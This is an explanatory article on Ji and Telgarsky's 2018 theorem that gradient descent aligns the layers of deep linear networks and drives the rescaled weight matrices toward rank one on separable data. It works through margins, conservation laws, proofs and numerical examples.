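# The low-rank bias of gradient descent in deep linear networks: Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 theorem and its tests in nonlinear models

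## What do rank, margin and implicit bias mean in a deep linear network?

A deep linear network is a neural network that multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It has little practical use because a single matrix could compute the same function. Theorists study it because its training resembles that of ordinary neural networks in several respects but is simple enough for exact proofs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training objective. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that on two-class data that a hyperplane can separate, gradient descent drives each weight matrix, once rescaled, towards a matrix of rank one. No term in the training objective rewards low rank. A tendency that comes from the training method rather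 than an explicit penalty is called implicit bias. Researchers have since looked for the same tendency in nonlinear networks, with mixed results.

### The network and its training problem

A network of depth $L$ has weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and sends an input vector $x$ to $W_L\cdots W_1x$. The product $W_L\cdots W_1$ is its end-to-end map. In a two-class problem the output is a single number whose sign gives the predicted class. The last matrix is then a single row, and so is the end-to-end map, which one can treat as a vector $w$ that gives each input the score $w^\top x$. Take a network with two layers:

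$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\\ 0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so the network can represent only linear functions of $x$, and a single layer can already represent all of those. Depth adds redundancy, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, the second entry of $W_2$ is zero, so the second row of $W_1$ does not affect the output. If that row changes from $(0.8,-0.6)$ to $(0,0)$ or $(4,-3)$, the network still computes $3x_1+4x_2$.

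Training starts from examples $(x_i,y_i)$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a loss function $\ell$ that falls as the signed score $y_i\,w^\top x_i$ rises. Let $\mathcal R$ be the average loss over the examples. Gradient descent updates all the layers at once by the rule

$$W_k(t+1)=W_k(t)-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_k},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, which turns the rule into the differential equation $dW_k/dt=-\partial\mathcal R/\partial W_k$. Proofs are often cleaner for gradient flow, partly because it can never increase the loss.

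Gradient descent updates the individual factors, and the loss is not convex as a function of them. The graph of a convex function never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. The smallest case has two scalar weights and the squared loss $\tfrac12(\sigma-w_1w_2)^2$, and Wendin and Altafini (2025) work through it in full in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. When $\sigma=1$, the loss is zero at both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, but it is $\tfrac12$ halfway between them, at the origin. The minima form the hyperbola $w_1w_2=1$, and the origin is a saddle point, where the loss falls along the line $w_1=w_2$ and rises along $w_1=-w_2$. As a function of the product $w_1w_2$ alone, the same loss is an ordinary parabola, which is convex.

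Adding a second weight also changes the speed of training, even though the network can represent the same functions. With a single weight, gradient flow reduces this squared loss at a constant relative rate of 2. With two weights, the relative rate is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which is close to zero near the origin, so the loss of a network that starts with tiny weights plateaus before it falls.

This non-convexity is fairly benign. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that for the squared loss, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. With three or more weight matrices, some saddles are so flat that second derivatives don't identify a descent direction, so convergence still has to be proved separately.

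### Rank and its continuous stand-ins

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of channels, $W=\sum_j\sigma_ju_jv_j^\top$. Each channel has an input direction $v_j$ (a right singular vector), an output direction $u_j$ (a left singular vector) and a non-negative gain $\sigma_j$ (a singular value). The input directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions. In the example, $W_1$ sends $v_1=(0.6,0.8)$ to $(5,0)$ and $v_2=(0.8,-0.6)$ to $(0,1)$. Its singular values are therefore 5 and 1, and its output directions are the two coordinate axes.

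The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, here 2. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value, here 5. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the root of the sum of all squared singular values, which equals the root of the sum of all squared entries: $\sqrt{25+1}=\sqrt{26}\approx5.10$. Two ratios compare the norms:

$$\text{alignment ratio}=\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|W\|_F},\qquad \text{stable rank}=\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

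$W_1$ has an alignment ratio of 0.981 and a stable rank of 1.04. The matrix has full rank, but its first channel accounts for 25/26 of its squared size. The stable rank of any non-zero matrix lies between 1 and the rank, and it equals 1 exactly when the matrix has rank one.

The other two choices for the second row of $W_1$ give quite different numbers, although all three networks compute the same function.

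| Second row of $W_1$ | Singular values | Rank | Frobenius norm | Alignment ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5, 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 5, 1 | 2 | 5.10 | 0.981 | 1.04 |
| (4, −3) | 5, 5 | 2 | 7.07 | 0.707 | 2.00 |

So these matrices all give the same training loss. Because the end-to-end map is a single row, it has rank one whatever the rank of $W_1$. Claims about the rank of the weight matrices are therefore separate from claims about the rank of the learned map, which are trivial when the network has one output.

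Researchers measure stable rank because tiny changes to a matrix can change its exact rank. Changing a single entry by one billionth can raise the rank of the first matrix in the table from one to two, while its stable rank barely changes. The two measures can also differ greatly. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of an $n\times n$ matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Its rank is $n$, but its stable rank stays below 4/3 however large $n$ is.

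Stable rank is more robust than rank, but it lacks a property that matters for networks in particular. The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of any factor, but Ipsen and Saibaba show that the stable rank of a product can exceed that of its factors. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(10,1)$ and $(1,10)$ each have stable rank 1.01, and their product is ten times the identity, which has stable rank 2. Nearly rank-one layers can therefore multiply to a map that is far from rank one, if the strong channel of one layer feeds the weak channel of the next.

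### Separable data and the margin

For data, take four points from a demonstration by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. The points $(0.5,1.5)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$ have label $+1$, and their mirror images through the origin have label $-1$. (The original set has twelve further points, which lie farther from the boundary and do not affect the answer.)

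Data are linearly separable if some vector $w$ gives every example a positive signed score, $y_i\,w^\top x_i>0$. Geometrically, a hyperplane through the origin then separates the two classes. The end-to-end vector $(3,4)$ classifies the training data perfectly, with signed scores of 7.5 and 6.5, and so does any other vector whose direction falls within an arc of about 127 degrees.

The margin ranks them. It is the smallest signed distance from a data point to the hyperplane,

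$$\min_i\ \frac{y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\|w\|},$$

and it depends only on the direction of $w$. For $(3,4)$, which has length 5, the distances are 1.5 and 1.3, so the margin is 1.3. The maximum-margin direction makes the smallest distance as large as possible. Here it is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which puts all four points at distance $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. The points at the minimum distance are the support vectors, and the classifier itself is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard method that long predates deep learning. A large margin is desirable because known bounds on the error rate for new data improve as the margin grows.

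### Why the weights grow without limit

The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, $\ell(s)=\ln(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the signed score. It is positive for every finite $s$ and shrinks towards zero roughly as $e^{-s}$. Once $w$ separates the data, doubling its length doubles every score and lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so no finite $w$ minimizes the loss.

Soudry and colleagues give a short proof that there is not even a finite point where the gradient vanishes. Let $w_*$ be any separating vector and write $z_i=y_ix_i$. The inner product of $w_*$ with the gradient of the total loss is

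$$\sum_i \ell'(w^\top z_i)\;w_*^\top z_i .$$

The slope $\ell'$ is always negative and $w_*^\top z_i$ is always positive, so every term is negative and the sum cannot be zero for any finite $w$. Gradient descent with a small enough step size brings the gradient of this smooth loss to zero in the limit, which can only happen if the length of $w$ goes to infinity.

In a deep linear network, the length of the end-to-end vector $w$ is at most the product of the Frobenius norms of the layers. If the loss goes to zero, $w$ must grow without bound, so at least one weight matrix must too. The weights then have no finite limit, and one can ask only whether the rescaled matrices $W_k/\|W_k\|_F$ and the direction $w/\|w\|$ converge.

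Growth also makes the choice of direction count for more and more. On the four example points the average logistic loss behaves as follows.

| Length of $w$ | Loss along (0.6, 0.8) | Loss along the maximum-margin direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.0 |

### Implicit bias in a single layer

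When many solutions fit the data equally well, the training method determines which one is reached. The simplest case is linear regression with the squared loss. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient flow then converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point.

Separable classification works differently. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a single linear predictor, from any starting point and with any sufficiently small fixed step size, follows

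$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a signed score of at least 1, and it points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most like $\log\log t$, and for almost all data sets it stays bounded. It becomes negligible relative to the length of $w(t)$, so $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges to the maximum-margin direction. In the example, $\hat w=(0.5,0.5)$.

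Gradient descent turns $w$ towards the maximum-margin direction because the loss has an exponential tail. Each example pulls $w$ towards its own $z_i$ with a strength of roughly $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is its signed score. At $w=(3,4)$ the signed scores are 7.5 for $(0.5,1.5)$ and 6.5 for $(1.5,0.5)$, so the second point pulls $e\approx2.7$ times as hard and turns $w$ towards the diagonal. At $(6,8)$, the same direction at twice the length, it pulls $e^2\approx7.4$ times as hard. As $w$ grows, the points nearest the boundary supply almost the whole gradient, and the maximum-margin direction is the one built only from those points. Losses whose tails fall off only polynomially do not lead to this direction.

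The direction converges extremely slowly. For almost all data sets its error falls only like $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$, so halving the error in the direction means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the training loss has become negligible. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a nonlinear convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. In the linear theory, such a rise happens because the weights grow longer, which increases the loss on the remaining mistakes without creating new ones.

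Whether training converges to the maximum-margin direction depends on the optimizer as well as on the data and the loss. Gradient descent does converge to it, and according to the literature review in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), later work found the same limit for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, and for gradient descent with momentum. Adam is a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately. Soudry and colleagues ran it for two million epochs on data whose second coordinate they had multiplied by 20, and it did not reach the maximum-margin direction.

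Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, explain much of the discrepancy. Adam's formula contains a small stability constant, $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch. While the gradients are large compared with this constant, Adam favours a margin that measures $w$ by its largest entry instead of its length. It turns towards the ordinary maximum margin only much later, after a time that grows at least as fast as a power of one over the constant. On the four stretched points, maximising the ordinary margin gives a direction of about $(0.15,0.99)$, while maximising the largest-entry margin gives the diagonal.

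Everything so far concerns a predictor with one trainable layer. Soudry and colleagues could apply their theorem directly to a multi-layer network only when training changes just one of the layers. When all the layers change together, the direction of the end-to-end vector needs a new proof. There is also a new question, which doesn't arise with a single layer, about the structure of the individual matrices.

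## What did Ji and Telgarsky prove in 2018?

Ji and Telgarsky settled both questions, the direction of the end-to-end vector and the structure of the individual matrices, for fully connected linear networks with a single output. They posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it the following year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The network can have any number of layers of any width, but the data must be linearly separable. Training must start from weights where the gradient is not zero and the loss is no higher than that of an all-zero network. The main results concern gradient flow, but nearly the same results hold for gradient descent if its steps shrink as the weights grow.

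### The two theorems

Let $u_k$ and $v_k$ be the top output and input directions of $W_k$, the ones that belong to its largest singular value. Theorem 2.2 of the paper establishes four limits as training time goes to infinity:

$$\mathcal R\to 0,\qquad \|W_k\|_F\to\infty,\qquad \left\|\frac{W_k}{\|W_k\|_F}-u_kv_k^\top\right\|_F\to 0,\qquad |v_{k+1}^\top u_k|\to 1.$$

Training drives the loss to zero, and the norm of every layer grows without bound. Each layer's weight matrix, rescaled to norm one, approaches the rank-one matrix given by its strongest input and output directions. The strongest output direction of each layer also aligns, up to sign, with the strongest input direction of the next.

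The limit of the loss is a substantial result in itself, because known theorems on how gradient descent avoids saddle points apply when the weights converge, and here they grow to infinity. Alignment matters because the product of nearly rank-one layers need not be nearly rank-one. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(10,1)$ and $(1,10)$ multiply to 10 times the identity. Once the layers are aligned, the length of the end-to-end vector $w$ approaches its largest possible value, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Its direction approaches $\pm v_1$, the top input direction of the first layer.

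None of this requires an exponential tail. The loss only has to have a continuous, strictly negative slope, fall to zero on one side and grow without limit on the other, so losses with polynomial tails qualify too. The tail matters for the other main result, Theorem 2.8, which identifies the direction. For the exponential and logistic losses, and for almost all data sets whose support vectors span the input space,

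$$\frac{w}{\prod_k\|W_k\|_F}\to\bar u,$$

where $\bar u$ is the maximum-margin direction. The version for gradient descent covers only the logistic loss, because its proof needs a loss with bounded slope.

Ji and Telgarsky combine the two theorems in a corollary about the rescaled network:

$$\min_i\,y_i\,\frac{W_L}{\|W_L\|_F}\cdots\frac{W_1}{\|W_1\|_F}\,x_i\;\to\;\max_{\|A_1\|_F=\dots=\|A_L\|_F=1}\ \min_i\,y_i\,A_L\cdots A_1x_i.$$

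In the limit, the trained network attains the largest possible margin among all networks whose layers each have norm one. This condition is stricter than requiring a good $w$, because it also penalizes layers that, in Ji and Telgarsky's phrase, "waste norm" on parts that don't contribute to the output.

### What "rank one" means here

In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, only the rescaled weight matrices approach rank one. The weight matrices themselves don't converge, and at any finite time a layer may have full rank. Summaries of the theorem tend to omit the rescaling, which makes them wrong if taken literally. Vardi writes that the weight matrices converge to matrices of rank one, and so do Le and Jegelka (2022) in *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon*.

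The four data points from the previous section give a case that one can solve by hand. Take two layers, with $W_1$ starting as the $2\times2$ identity matrix and $W_2$ as $(0,0)$, and train with the average logistic loss. Let $q=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ be the maximum-margin direction and $p=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ the direction perpendicular to it. Because the data are symmetric about the diagonal, gradient flow keeps the form

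$$W_1=a\,qq^\top+pp^\top,\qquad W_2=\sqrt{a^2-1}\;q^\top,$$

with a single number $a$ that grows from 1 to infinity. The singular values of $W_1$ are $a$ and 1.

| Training time | Loss | Singular values of $W_1$ | Alignment ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.00, 1 | 0.707 | 2.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.13 | 1.41, 1 | 0.816 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.24, 1 | 0.913 | 1.20 |
| 19,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.16, 1 | 0.953 | 1.10 |
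| 4.6 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.10, 1 | 0.981 | 1.04 |

The smaller singular value of $W_1$ stays constant throughout training while the other grows. $W_1$ therefore always has rank two, and it approaches rank one only in the sense that the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger one approaches zero. The number of singular values above an absolute threshold of 0.01 would stay at two, but the number above a fixed fraction of the largest would eventually drop to one.

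This behaviour is not peculiar to the example. In any two-layer network that starts with $W_2=0$, gradient flow never takes a singular value of $W_1$ below its starting value. For networks of any depth, Ji and Telgarsky show that

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D,$$

where the constant $D$ depends only on the starting weights. The left side is the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the largest. The bound therefore keeps the weaker channels from growing past a fixed size, but it doesn't make them shrink. In the example $D$ is 3, and the actual leftover stays at 1.

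The table also shows how slow convergence can be. The drop in stable rank from 1.10 to 1.04 between the last two rows takes more than two billion times as long as all the training before it. Ji and Telgarsky prove no rate of convergence and list finding one as an open problem. A single layer also approaches the maximum-margin direction slowly. According to *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026), only aggressively large steps can improve that rate, and they make the method resemble normalized gradient descent. Statements about the limit therefore don't predict how a network will behave after an ordinary number of training steps.

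Theorem 2.2 does not show that each rescaled layer converges to a fixed matrix, although the usual paraphrase suggests it does. The theorem shows that each rescaled layer approaches the rank-one matrix $u_k v_k^\top$, but $u_k$ and $v_k$ change during training, so the layer could keep rotating forever. Theorem 2.8 determines the limiting direction only of $v_1$. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that, under gradient flow with the exponential or logistic loss, each rescaled layer does converge to a fixed rank-one matrix. This proof doesn't need the condition on the support vectors, but it assumes that training has already made the total loss low enough that the network classifies every example correctly.

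### The layers become simpler, but the classifier doesn't

The theorem concerns only how the network distributes a given function over its layers. It is not evidence that gradient descent prefers low-rank functions, because the end-to-end map of a one-output network always has rank at most one.

Whatever its depth, the network converges to the same maximum-margin direction as a single linear layer trained on the same data, so error bounds based on the margin apply equally to both limits. In the worked example, the end-to-end vector points in exactly the maximum-margin direction as soon as training begins, while the stable rank of $W_1$ is still close to 2. The rescaled margin in the corollary starts well below its maximum of $\sqrt2$, entirely because the channel $p$ adds to the norm of $W_1$ without affecting the output.

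A calculation by Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, helps to explain why depth drops out. Suppose the network must compute a given vector $w$, and one wants the layers to be as small as possible in total squared norm. The minimum is

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=w^\top}\ \sum_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_F^2=L\,\|w\|^{2/L}.$$

For $w=(3,4)$ and two layers, this minimum is 10. The three networks tabulated in the previous section compute the same vector, but their totals are 26, 27 and 51. Even the one with a rank-one first layer is far from the minimum, because its two layers differ so much in size. A network reaches the minimum only if its layers all have rank one, have equal norms and are aligned with their neighbours.

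For any fixed depth, the formula depends only on the length of $w$ and increases with it. Finding the smallest layers that give every example a signed score of at least 1 therefore means finding the shortest $w$ that does so, and that vector points in the maximum-margin direction. The minimum-norm solution thus has both rank-one layers and the maximum margin, but the learned function is no simpler than the one learned with a single layer.

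### The synthetic experiments

The experiments in Ji and Telgarsky's paper use small synthetic data sets, apart from a preliminary run on the nonlinear network AlexNet. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer linear network and a single linear layer on the same separable points. Both converged to the same maximum-margin separator, and the alignment ratio of every layer in the deep network approached 1 as the loss fell.

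The other experiment shows the alignment between layers. The data were two well-separated circles of points, one for each class, and the network had three layers. Ji and Telgarsky plotted the points after each layer. The circles flattened towards a line along that layer's top output direction, and the top input direction of the next layer lay along the same line. This follows from the theorems, because the product of the first $k$ layers approaches $u_k\bar u^\top$, up to scale and sign. That matrix sends an input $x$ to $(\bar u^\top x)\,u_k$, which depends on $x$ only through its signed distance from the separating hyperplane.

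In the worked example, the first layer stretches the data along $q$ without changing it in the other direction. Before training, the point $(0.5,1.5)$ lies 1.41 along $q$ and 0.71 away from the line along $q$. At time 19,000, the first layer sends it to a point 4.47 along $q$ and still 0.71 away from the line. The data therefore looks flat only after rescaling. The experiments illustrate the theorems more than they test them, since they use the kind of network and data that the theorems already cover.

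### How the result relates to other work from 2018

Citations to "Ji and Telgarsky (2018)" can be ambiguous because the two published another paper on implicit bias that year, *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*. It studies a single linear layer on data that need not be separable, and shows that any data set splits uniquely into a separable part and a remainder that can't be separated. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit in a maximum-margin direction for the separable part and converge to the finite best fit on the remainder. The paper doesn't cover deep networks or prove anything about the rank of weight matrices.

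The closest predecessor is a paper by Gunasekar and colleagues, which appeared in June 2018, four months before the alignment paper. It proves that a fully connected linear network of any depth, with one output and the exponential loss, converges to the maximum-margin direction, but only under the assumptions that the loss goes to zero, the weights converge in direction to a separator with positive margin, and the gradient with respect to the end-to-end vector also converges in direction.

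Gunasekar and colleagues made these assumptions deliberately, to study which solution training reaches separately from whether it reaches one. But the assumptions concern the course of training, so nobody can check them beforehand. Ji and Telgarsky objected in particular that the convergence of the gradients is hard to interpret and justify. Their own conditions concern the data, the loss, the starting weights and the step size, and from these they prove that the loss converges to zero and derive the limiting direction. They also describe the individual layers, which the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues does not. The earlier theorem is less restrictive about step sizes, since it allows any bounded sequence, provided the assumed convergence takes place.

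Most of the paper by Gunasekar and colleagues is about a different linear architecture, in which they show that depth does matter. They replaced every layer but the last with a convolution, which applies one filter at every position of the input, wrapping around at the ends, and they made each filter as wide as the input. Such a network can still compute every linear function of its input. But under similar assumptions, a two-layer version converges to the predictor that meets the margin constraints with the smallest sum of absolute Fourier coefficients, which favours predictors built from few frequencies.

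With $L$ layers, the corresponding penalty is the $\ell_{2/L}$ quasi-norm of the Fourier coefficients, which favours sparse solutions more strongly as depth increases. For more than two layers the problem is not convex, and the theorem guarantees only a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum. Depth can therefore change the learned function even when every layer is linear, although in a fully connected network with one output it changes only the weight matrices.

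## Why do the weight matrices approach rank one?

Gradient flow preserves a certain difference between neighbouring layers. In a network with one output, this keeps all but one channel of each layer from growing past a fixed size, which can be proved with the chain rule and a few lines of linear algebra. On separable data the remaining channel grows without limit, so it eventually accounts for almost all of the matrix.

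### What gradient flow conserves

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end vector $w$. By the chain rule, the gradient for layer $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_k}=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^\top\,g^\top\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^\top.$$

The first factor is a column and the other two multiply to a row, so each layer's gradient has rank one at every moment. That alone doesn't make the layers low-rank, because rank-one updates in different directions can add up to a matrix of any rank. The useful fact is a relation between the gradients of neighbouring layers. Multiplying the gradient for layer $k+1$ by $W_{k+1}^\top$ on the left gives the same matrix as multiplying the gradient for layer $k$ by $W_k^\top$ on the right:

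$$W_{k+1}^\top\,\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_{k+1}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_k}\,W_k^\top.$$

This identity holds because different weight matrices can give the same linear network. For any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $W_k$ by $MW_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ by $W_{k+1}M^{-1}$ leaves the product of the layers, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If $M=I+\varepsilon S$ for small $\varepsilon$, the first-order change in the loss is $\varepsilon$ times the inner product of $S$ with the difference between the two sides of the identity. This change must be zero for every $S$, so the two sides are equal. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses the same invariance to prove a conservation law for tensor networks, which multiply arrays of numbers in arbitrary patterns.

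Under gradient flow each weight matrix moves along its negative gradient, so the identity becomes $W_{k+1}^\top\dot W_{k+1}=\dot W_kW_k^\top$, where the dot denotes a time derivative. Adding the transpose to each side turns both into derivatives of products:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}\right)=\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_kW_k^\top\right).$$

The difference $E_k=W_kW_k^\top-W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ therefore stays constant during training. Both terms are square matrices with one row for each hidden unit between the two layers. The eigenvectors of $W_kW_k^\top$ are the output directions of layer $k$, and its eigenvalues are that layer's squared singular values. Similarly, the eigenvectors of $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ are the input directions of layer $k+1$, and its eigenvalues are that layer's squared singular values. The two layers are balanced if $E_k=0$.

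Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used only the balanced case of this law to study how depth can speed up training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that the law holds for any differentiable loss and any two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them, whatever the rest of the network looks like. They also proved a weaker version for ReLU networks, which applies to each hidden unit separately.

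Taking the trace of $E_k$ gives a simpler law for the overall sizes of the layers:

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_{k+1}\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}E_k.$$

The right side never changes, so if one layer's norm grows without bound, all the others do too.

The full matrix law also explains the example in the previous section, where $W_1$ started as the identity and $W_2$ as zero. $E_1$ therefore starts as the identity, so $W_1W_1^\top=I+W_2^\top W_2$ at all times. The first singular value of $W_1$ is $\sqrt{1+\|W_2\|^2}$, which grows with $\|W_2\|$, while the second stays at 1.

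### Balanced layers

Suppose that every pair of neighbouring layers starts balanced. Then $W_kW_k^\top=W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ throughout training. Since the two sides are the same matrix, they have the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Neighbouring layers therefore share their non-zero singular values, and the output directions of one are the input directions of the next. (If several singular values coincide, Arora and colleagues allow for a rotation among their directions.)

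In a network with one output, the last layer is a single row, so it has only one non-zero singular value. The layer before it must have the same single non-zero singular value, and by the same argument so must each earlier layer. Every layer therefore has rank one and the same norm $\sigma$, the layers are perfectly aligned, and the end-to-end vector has length $\sigma^L$.

In the balanced case, the weight matrices already have rank one at the start, so gradient flow preserves rank one rather than producing it. A random start is almost never balanced, because random square matrices almost always have full rank.

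Gradient descent with finite steps also preserves a chain of aligned rank-one layers. If $W_k=s_ku_ku_{k-1}^\top$ for each layer, the gradient for every layer after the first is a multiple of $u_ku_{k-1}^\top$, so a step changes only the number $s_k$. In the first layer, a step can also change the input direction, but not the output direction. Radhakrishnan, Nichani and colleagues (2020), in *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that a one-output network always has an initialization from which ordinary gradient descent keeps the layers aligned, for any real-valued loss and any data on which gradient descent brings the loss to zero.

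The argument depends on the last layer being a single row. In the balanced diagonal networks that Wendin and Altafini analyse, the layers also share their singular values at all times, but the number of non-zero values can be as large as the number of outputs.

### Any other start

From an unbalanced start, neighbouring layers agree only up to the constant matrix $E_k$. Ji and Telgarsky add up the possible discrepancies in a single number,

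$$D=\max_k\|W_k(0)\|_F^2-\|W_L(0)\|_F^2+\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\|E_k\|_2,$$

which is zero if all the layers start balanced. Their Lemma 2.6 consists of the bound on the weaker channels quoted in the previous section and a bound on alignment. At every time during gradient flow,

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D$$

and

$$(v_{k+1}^\top u_k)^2\ge1-\frac{D+\|W_k(0)\|_2^2+\|W_{k+1}(0)\|_2^2}{\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2}.$$

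To prove the first bound, write $\sigma_k=\|W_k\|_2$ for the largest singular value of layer $k$. No direction can give $W_kW_k^\top$ a larger value than $\sigma_k^2$, and that includes the top input direction of the next layer, $v_{k+1}$. Therefore

$$\sigma_k^2\ge v_{k+1}^\top W_kW_k^\top v_{k+1}=\sigma_{k+1}^2+v_{k+1}^\top E_kv_{k+1}\ge\sigma_{k+1}^2-\|E_k\|_2.$$

In words, the strongest channel of a layer can be weaker than that of the next layer only by a fixed amount. Chaining this inequality from layer $k$ to the last layer gives

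$$\sigma_k^2\ge\sigma_L^2-\sum_{j=k}^{L-1}\|E_j\|_2,$$

while the law for the norms gives

$$\|W_k\|_F^2=\|W_L\|_F^2+\|W_k(0)\|_F^2-\|W_L(0)\|_F^2.$$

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels $\sigma_L^2$ and $\|W_L\|_F^2$, which are equal because the last layer is a row. These are the only terms on the right-hand sides that can grow. What remains depends only on the initial weights and is at most $D$.

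The second bound comes from measuring how strongly layer $k+1$ responds to the top output direction of layer $k$, which is the squared length $\|W_{k+1}u_k\|^2$. By the conservation law it equals $\sigma_k^2-u_k^\top E_ku_k$, so it is at least $\sigma_k^2-\|W_k(0)\|_2^2$. On the other hand, the strongest channel of layer $k+1$ contributes $(v_{k+1}^\top u_k)^2\sigma_{k+1}^2$ to this squared length, and all its other channels together contribute at most $D$. Hence

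$$\sigma_k^2-\|W_k(0)\|_2^2\le(v_{k+1}^\top u_k)^2\,\sigma_{k+1}^2+D.$$

The conservation law also gives $\sigma_k^2\ge\sigma_{k+1}^2-\|W_{k+1}(0)\|_2^2$. Substituting this into the left side and dividing by $\sigma_{k+1}^2$ gives the bound. If the two directions were far apart, the strongest output of layer $k$ would enter layer $k+1$ along directions with small singular values, which are too small to account for the response.

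### A worked example

Take two layers with

$$W_2(0)=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1(0)=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the four data points used earlier. Multiplied by their labels, they all become $(0.5,1.5)$ or $(1.5,0.5)$. The first coordinate is positive in both cases, so the starting vector $w=(0.03,0)$ already classifies every point correctly, and the loss begins slightly below that of an all-zero network, as the theorem requires.

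The squared norms of the layers are 0.02 and 0.09, and the conserved difference is

$$E_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.08&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its spectral norm is 0.08, so $D=0.09-0.09+0.08=0.08$. Throughout training,

$$W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2+\begin{pmatrix}-0.08&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

At any point in training, some unit vector $p$ is perpendicular to $W_2$. The first term on the right is zero for that vector, so $\|W_1^\top p\|^2=p^\top E_1p\le0.01$. The smaller singular value of $W_1$ is at most $\|W_1^\top p\|$, so it never rises above its starting value of 0.1.

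The difference $\|W_1\|_F^2-\|W_1\|_2^2$ is therefore at most 0.01, an eighth of the bound $D$. $D$ is larger because it uses the largest starting norm among all the layers, which here is that of $W_2$. Using the starting norm of $W_1$ in the proof instead gives $0.02-0.09+0.08=0.01$, which agrees with the direct calculation.

The leftover stays put while the norm grows, so both bounds tighten.

| $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Stable rank of $W_1$ at most (from $D$) | Stable rank at most (from 0.01) | Angle between $u_1$ and $\pm v_2$ at most | Lowest loss possible at this size |
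|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.087 | 1.010 | 24° | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.0081 | 1.0010 | 7.7° | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 1.0008 | 1.0001 | 2.4° | 3 × 10⁻⁶² |

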